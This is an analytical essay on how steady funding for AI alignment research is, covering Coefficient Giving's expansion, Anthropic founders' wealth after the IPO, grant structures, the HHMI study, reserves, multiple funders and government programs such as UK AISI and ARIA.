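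An interruption could also do more harm in alignment than it did in fusion if powerful AI arrives soon. A reactor delayed by ten years would still produce electricity. Coefficient's managers think AI could transform society within the next few years. If they are right, a method for controlling AI might come too late after an 18-month gap in the work. If progress is slower, researchers would have time to recover from a gap of that length.

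### If the surge ends

Coefficient is expanding partly because it expects other donors to arrive, although it says it does not know how much they will give or when. It made a similar bet in global health in 2026, when it added $825 million to its giving on the advice of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and called the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state." The announcement of the Transformative AI Fund quotes this and argues for a similar surge in AI. Coefficient has not called its AI giving temporary and says it aims to keep growing while it finds good opportunities.

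A fall in giving would take time to reach laboratories. Coefficient's new commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026. Suppose they return to $351 million a year from 2027 onward, and Coefficient pays every grant in three equal yearly installments. Grantees would receive about $506 million in 2026 and $567 million in both 2027 and 2028. Their funding would not fall until 2029, when it would drop 38 percent to $351 million.

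Anthropic's founders are among the donors who could prevent such a drop. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) reports that they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The company went public on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) values the founders' combined stake at roughly $150 billion at the offer price, which would make the pledge worth about $120 billion.

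How much of this arrives each year depends on how quickly the founders give and what happens to the shares. In estimating future giving, Ransohoff assumes that donors spend about 10 percent a year, or $12 billion in the founders' case. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* objects that wealthy people have tended to give away only 1 or 1.5 percent a year, even during earlier campaigns to encourage philanthropy. If the founders gave 1 percent and the shares lost half their value, their giving to all causes would total $600 million a year, less than Coefficient alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

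A fall of that size would not be unusual. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the financial firm Truist of 32 of the biggest public offerings, in which more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50 percent at some point in their first year. Before the offering, prospective investors had lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value from as much as $2 trillion in early October to $1.2 or $1.3 trillion in November. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day.

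The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 each, those shares were worth about $1.9 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell the rest. Other employees can sell up to 10 percent of their holdings immediately. The largest fortunes may therefore stay tied to Anthropic's share price until late 2027.

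The technology-heavy Nasdaq index, which includes Meta, fell more than 11 percent between early October and the day of the offering. A deeper fall could reduce the wealth of Coefficient's main donors and their expected successors, and lead AI companies to cut their own research budgets. A theorist, a nonprofit laboratory and a company team could then all lose funding in the same year.

Growing during a funding surge can still be worth the risk. Suppose a laboratory has $5 million in reserves and a $10 million annual budget, half of it from its main funder, which offers another $20 million a year. If the funder has a 10 percent chance of leaving each year and replacing it would take 18 months, accepting the offer raises the laboratory's expected annual loss from 2.5 to 10.8 percent of a year's output. The loss rises because the funder's share of the budget grows to 83 percent and the reserves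 now cover only two months of spending. But the laboratory can do three times as much research until the funder leaves, and it would then still have $5 million a year from others and the same reserves as before.

The harm comes from having to grow and then shrink quickly. Some of the new staff will have left secure jobs to join, and other donors may have given their money elsewhere because the laboratory seemed well funded. In September 2026, Coefficient opened Project Tailwind to find founders for new AI safety organizations, many of whom it hopes to attract from AI companies. The new organizations' starting grants could run out just as the rest of the field is looking for money.

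## What makes research funding steadier, and what it costs

### Promising money ahead of time

Congress can make a program's funding steadier with an advance appropriation, which approves money this year that the program may spend only in a later year. The program faces as many votes as before, but if it loses a vote, it still has a year of money left. Congress has funded most veterans' medical care this way since fiscal 2011, so veterans' hospitals can stay open when lawmakers miss a budget deadline.

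Even when Congress approves money years ahead, a later Congress can take it back. For decades, lawmakers funded public broadcasting two years ahead to keep it out of yearly political fights. In July 2025, Congress rescinded $1.1 billion that it had approved for fiscal 2026 and 2027. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed the money, soon announced that it would close.

An agency can also set aside the money for a whole grant at the start. The grantee then no longer depends on later appropriations, though the agency can still end the grant and keep whatever the grantee has not drawn. Switching to this system is expensive. If an agency with a steady budget of $100 million has always paid its five-year grants in yearly installments, it will still owe installments on the old grants when it starts paying for new ones in full.

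| Year after the switch | Owed on old grants | Left for new grants | New awards, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 million | $20 million | 20% |
| 2 | $60 million | $40 million | 40% |
| 3 | $40 million | $60 million | 60% |
| 4 | $20 million | $80 million | 80% |
| 5 | None | $100 million | 100% |

An agency that switches to paying for grants up front gives up two years' worth of new awards, and the loss falls mostly on people who do not yet have a grant. In 2025 the White House budget office had NIH pay for more of its grants up front, and NIH made fewer new awards.

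Private donors can promise several years of money without a legislature's approval. Coefficient Giving's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two years, less than half the length of a typical doctorate, and the laboratory is supposed to use the money to expand. Kairos, which runs programs that bring people into AI safety, has $50 million from Coefficient for two years. It doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. A long grant gives a group little security if the group grows until it needs all the money. Even Resolution, with $160 million, already expects to need more.

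Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has made a longer pledge of €50 million over three to seven years, according to GTR Foundation's *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million to Reduce Risks* (2026). The foundation, which he started with his sister, offers some grantees several years of support while they build an organization. The pledge amounts to almost €17 million a year over three years, but only about €7 million a year over seven. He could therefore give less after a bad year for his investments without breaking the pledge. The pledge also covers the fund as a whole, so a grantee can rely only on its own signed grant.

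### Funding scientists for longer

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for changing chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and it later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. He wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly without strong data in time for his renewal.

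Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, use this story to introduce a test of whether longer and freer funding leads to more such discoveries. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity that funds selected biologists rather than specific projects. Most of the biologists studied had an initial five-year term, during which they could change subject. The first review was lenient, and anyone the institute dropped received two more years of funding so they could look for other money without closing their laboratories.

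The theory behind the test is that scientists choose projects they expect to survive the next review. Suppose a scientist can pick a safe project that produces one good paper in each of two terms, or a novel one that produces nothing in the first term and has a 30 percent chance of producing ten in the second. The novel project produces three papers on average, compared with two for the safe one. But if the funder ends every grant that has produced nothing by the first review, nobody who wants to keep a laboratory will choose the novel project. In Manso's model, a funder gets more exploration by promising to continue after a poor start, even when stopping would by then be better. The funder also has to reward long-term success, or the scientist could do nothing during the first term.

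The Howard Hughes Medical Institute did not choose its scientists at random, so Azoulay and colleagues needed a similar group for comparison. They matched 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 against 393 winners of early-career prizes, who relied mainly on NIH funding. After dropping 49 people who had no good match, they gave more weight to the prize winners whose records most resembled the appointees'. They then compared how each group's output had changed.

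| Outcome | Estimated effect of a Howard Hughes appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the 5% most cited | 55% more |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | 97% more |
| Papers that did worse than any the scientist had published before | 35% more |

The Howard Hughes scientists also published more papers that hardly anyone cited, which would be hard to explain if the institute had only picked people who were about to become stars. Their subjects changed more too. The two groups' output stayed close for about three years, and the Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five, so a funder who evaluated the program in its third year would have found no benefit.

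The size of the effect is doubtful. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH*, a critique on a blog about science and its institutions, points out that before their appointments, the Howard Hughes scientists already had 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1 percent as the prize winners. By the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65, so most of the raw gap existed before the institute funded them. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for earlier success, but a committee that interviews candidates may notice promise that publication counts don't show.

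The Howard Hughes scientists also had more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than those funded by NIH. The difference in grant length has narrowed too. The study's figure of three years for a typical NIH grant comes from decades of older grants, and Nintil finds that fewer than a tenth are now that short. Capecchi's case shows that an NIH grantee could sometimes ignore the plan reviewers had approved.

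Scientists had to pass reviews to keep their Howard Hughes appointments. About 15.5 percent lost their appointments at the first review and 28 percent of the rest at the second, so roughly 61 percent passed both. The study therefore supports giving proven researchers longer terms with serious reviews. It is weaker evidence for funding new alignment groups this way, because their leaders often have no comparable record for a funder to judge.

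### Notice, reserves and endowments

The institute's two-year exit payments add little to the cost of its five-year terms. Of every 100 scientists on those terms, about 15 or 16 lost their appointments at the first review. Paying them in full for two more years would add 31 years of funding to the 500 already promised, or about 6 percent. A large alignment laboratory might need roughly two years to replace its main donor, so an exit grant of that length could cover the search. But a donor that collapses, as FTX did, cannot pay one.

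Reserves protect a group even if a donor goes bankrupt, provided the group does not have to return the money. But they tie up large sums. Redwood would need about $35 million, half of Coefficient's grant, to cover one year at the rate of that grant. Donors may also see a grantee with large reserves as less in need of support.

An endowment is a much larger reserve from which an organization spends only the investment returns. The Howard Hughes institute can promise long terms because it has an endowment and does not have to ask a legislature for its budget. The endowment was built largely on the sale of the Hughes Aircraft Company in 1985. If an endowment pays out 4 percent a year, Redwood would need one of $875 million to receive $35 million a year. That endowment would not be far below the total Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026. Endowments can also shrink, as Harvard's did when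 it lost more than a quarter of its value in the year to June 2009.

Money held in reserve also funds no research in the meantime, which is a serious objection if powerful AI is a few years away. Suppose a laboratory can spend a dollar now or save it for two years, and there is a 10 percent chance that its funder will leave by then. If the funder leaves, the saved dollar is worth three times as much as one spent today because it helps hold the team together. If the funder stays, the saved dollar is worth the same as one spent today. On average, the saved dollar is worth 1.2 times as much, so saving is better unless the chance that the research will come too late to matter exceeds 17 percent. If the funder has a 20 percent chance of leaving, that threshold rises to 29 percent.

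People who expect transformative AI very soon would put the chance of being too late well above either figure, so they would consider large reserves a mistake. Coefficient Giving similarly argues for giving money quickly because organizations need time to hire and plan, which makes money now worth more than the same amount in two years. But reserves may also help a laboratory hire good people now by letting it promise them three years of work.

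### Canada's support for neural networks

Admirers of patient funding often point to neural networks, software that learns from examples and is loosely modeled on brain cells. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004, when most AI researchers had little interest in neural networks, it started a research program that Hinton led and that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The program cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and its members kept their university posts. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

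CIFAR's part in this is easy to exaggerate. Hinton published his most famous early work on training networks in 1986, before he moved to Canada. LeCun spent much of the 1990s at the telephone company AT&T, developing networks that read handwritten checks. In 2012, Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, but they needed graphics chips designed for video games and a huge collection of labeled pictures that researchers in the United States had assembled. A group in Switzerland, outside CIFAR's program, had already won several smaller contests with similar networks.

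Neural networks would probably have succeeded without the CIFAR program, though perhaps some years later. The program kept a small group working together and attracted students to an unfashionable subject, which was a good return on so little money. But people remember it because neural networks worked, and they forget small, long-term programs whose ideas failed, so the example does not show how often such programs succeed.

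### Two large funders or one twice as big

A donor adviser argued in 2026 that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as large. With a second funder of that size, a grantee could survive one mistaken refusal. At Coefficient, a grant now usually needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This speeds up decisions, but it also means that two people can largely decide a laboratory's future. By the formula for expected loss, a group that has six months of reserves and needs 18 months to find new money would lose 5.5 percent of a year's output with two equal, independent funders, compared with 10 percent with one.

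The history of computing gives some support to this argument. The National Research Council describes how DARPA and the Office of Naval Research refused to fund Michael Stonebraker's work on relational databases in the 1970s because the Defense Department was already paying for other database research. The National Science Foundation and offices in the Air Force and the Navy paid for it instead, and the relational design became a dominant one. In the late 1940s, the Office of Naval Research began to doubt that the Whirlwind computer fitted its mission, but the Air Force wanted it for air defense and kept the project going.

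Whirlwind also supports the opposite view. It cost far more than planned and never became the flight simulator its builders had promised, and the air defense system it led to was almost obsolete when finished. The Air Force's decision looks wise now because both projects produced important advances in computing, but second sponsors have probably kept many failed projects alive too.

The adviser also doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient and GiveWell together gave about $1.4 billion in 2025, so by his rule they could give up to $2.8 billion the next year. He estimates the potential windfall from new AI fortunes at more than $37 billion. Much of that could go unspent for years unless someone built other organizations to distribute it.

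Those organizations would need grantmakers, though, and experienced ones are scarce. A second Coefficient would probably hire its first staff from the existing one. They might share the same blind spots and leave their former colleagues struggling with a heavier workload. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) proposes giving budgets to many part-time grantmakers instead, because they know people and projects that a foundation's staff don't. It claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. That may be true for small projects, but grants of that size do little for a laboratory that needs $35 million a year.

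Having more funders also gives a harmful project more chances to get money. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects 30 percent of good projects and wrongly approves 10 percent of harmful ones, and a project needs only one approval. If the funders decide independently, going from one funder to two cuts the share of good projects rejected from 30 percent to 9 percent, but raises the share of harmful projects approved from 10 percent to 19 percent.

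| Independent funders | Good projects that get nothing | Harmful projects that get funded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 19% |
| 10 | Almost none | 65% |

Philosophers call the second problem the unilateralist's curse. It matters in AI safety because a well-meant project could, for example, speed up the development of dangerous systems. The adviser replies that there would be fewer than fifteen large funders, who could consult each other before making risky grants. This would help, but funders who consult also start to agree, so a good project that one rejects is less likely to find another backer. They would do best to consult about possible harm but judge each project's promise independently. Consulting would also reduce the risk that two funders pay for the same work, though it would take staff time.

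Coefficient is also trying to attract more donors. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before. This protects its grantees if Moskovitz and Tuna give less, but the same staff still choose the grants. A separate foundation with its own staff would fix that, but if its money came from Anthropic's founders, the field would be no safer from a fall in AI shares.

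### Would governments be steadier?

Britain has the best record so far. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025, Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Even so, the institute started the Alignment Project that summer with £15 million, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported.

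UK AISI's Alignment Project gives researchers up to £1 million each. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had made grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). UK AISI received over 800 applications, so roughly one in 13 succeeded.

OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this, or 21 percent, and other AI companies also contributed, so the fund depends partly on the same industry as private donors do. The government planned a second round of grants, but researchers cannot count on the same companies and agencies to contribute every time. The institute also lost Geoffrey Irving, the scientist most closely associated with its alignment work. He was its chief scientist when the fund opened, and a year later he was leading Resolution with funding from Coefficient.

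The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's agency for high-risk research, has unusual legal protection. The 2022 law that created it lets ministers dissolve it, but not during the first ten years. ARIA set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a program that seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave, but has since changed the program's plans. Its managers are free to do this so that they can respond to new results. A team can therefore lose its place in a program even when the agency and its budget are secure.

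In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which puts more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. The Trump administration kept the organization but changed its purpose, much as Congress and DARPA's managers had done to AI research in the 1970s.

CAISI also works on AI Forge, the federal program for university research. It was taking proposals for its second cycle in autumn 2026, according to Manifund. Its awards last only one year, so a professor who uses one to admit a doctoral student has to find about four more years of funding elsewhere.

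Public money therefore has not been steadier than Coefficient's, at least for individual groups. Its main advantage is that it tends to be lost for different reasons. An election can lead to cuts in public funding but does not usually stop private donors from giving, while a fall in AI shares can reduce a donor's wealth without directly affecting a research council's budget. A group with both kinds of funding is safer than one with two donors who own the same shares. A treaty organization governed like CERN might provide even steadier funding, but the treaty would take years to negotiate.

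### The case for short commitments

All these protections make it harder to stop bad research. A funder that in 2016 committed its whole alignment budget for ten years would have chosen its research agendas before large language models existed. Some of that work might still be valuable, but the funder would have had no money left to study the systems that companies later built. Long support also creates a group of staff, students and supporters who have reasons to defend an agenda, and Congress finds it harder to change its own programs after about a decade.

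In a 2015 model described by Nintil, Vilkkumaa and colleagues recommend funding many projects and ending those that show little promise early on. The value of this approach depends on how well reviewers can judge young projects. Suppose a funder has $60 million for ten groups that each cost $2 million a year, and half of the groups are good. The funder can commit to all ten for three years, or review them after one year and replace any it drops with new groups, each of which has an even chance of being good.

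| Policy | Years of work by good groups | Good groups that complete all three years |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year commitment | 15 | 5 |
| Review that drops four of the five weak groups and one good one | 18 | 4 |
| Review no better than a coin toss | 15 | 2.5 |

An accurate review produces a fifth more good work for the same money. But if results come only after three uninterrupted years, a funder that makes long commitments finishes more good projects, and a careless review halves the number. These figures exclude the cost of closing some groups and training others, so they make short grants look better than they are.

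Short grants suit alignment research that yields something useful every few months, such as testing a method for monitoring AI agents. They suit a new theory less well, because one year may be too short to judge it. The Howard Hughes scientists would have looked ordinary after one year.

Nintil also objects that the model treats the supply of projects as fixed. Researchers propose what they think funders will pay for. If reviewers judge every grant strictly after a year, people whose ideas need longer to show results may never apply, and the reviewers will not know which ideas they missed.

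A funder can keep the right to stop funding a group without cutting it off suddenly. In the example, paying each of the five dropped groups for another six months would cost $5 million, or 8 percent of the budget. The funder would have to support fewer new groups, but people in the dropped groups could finish a paper, hand over their code and look for other work while still being paid.
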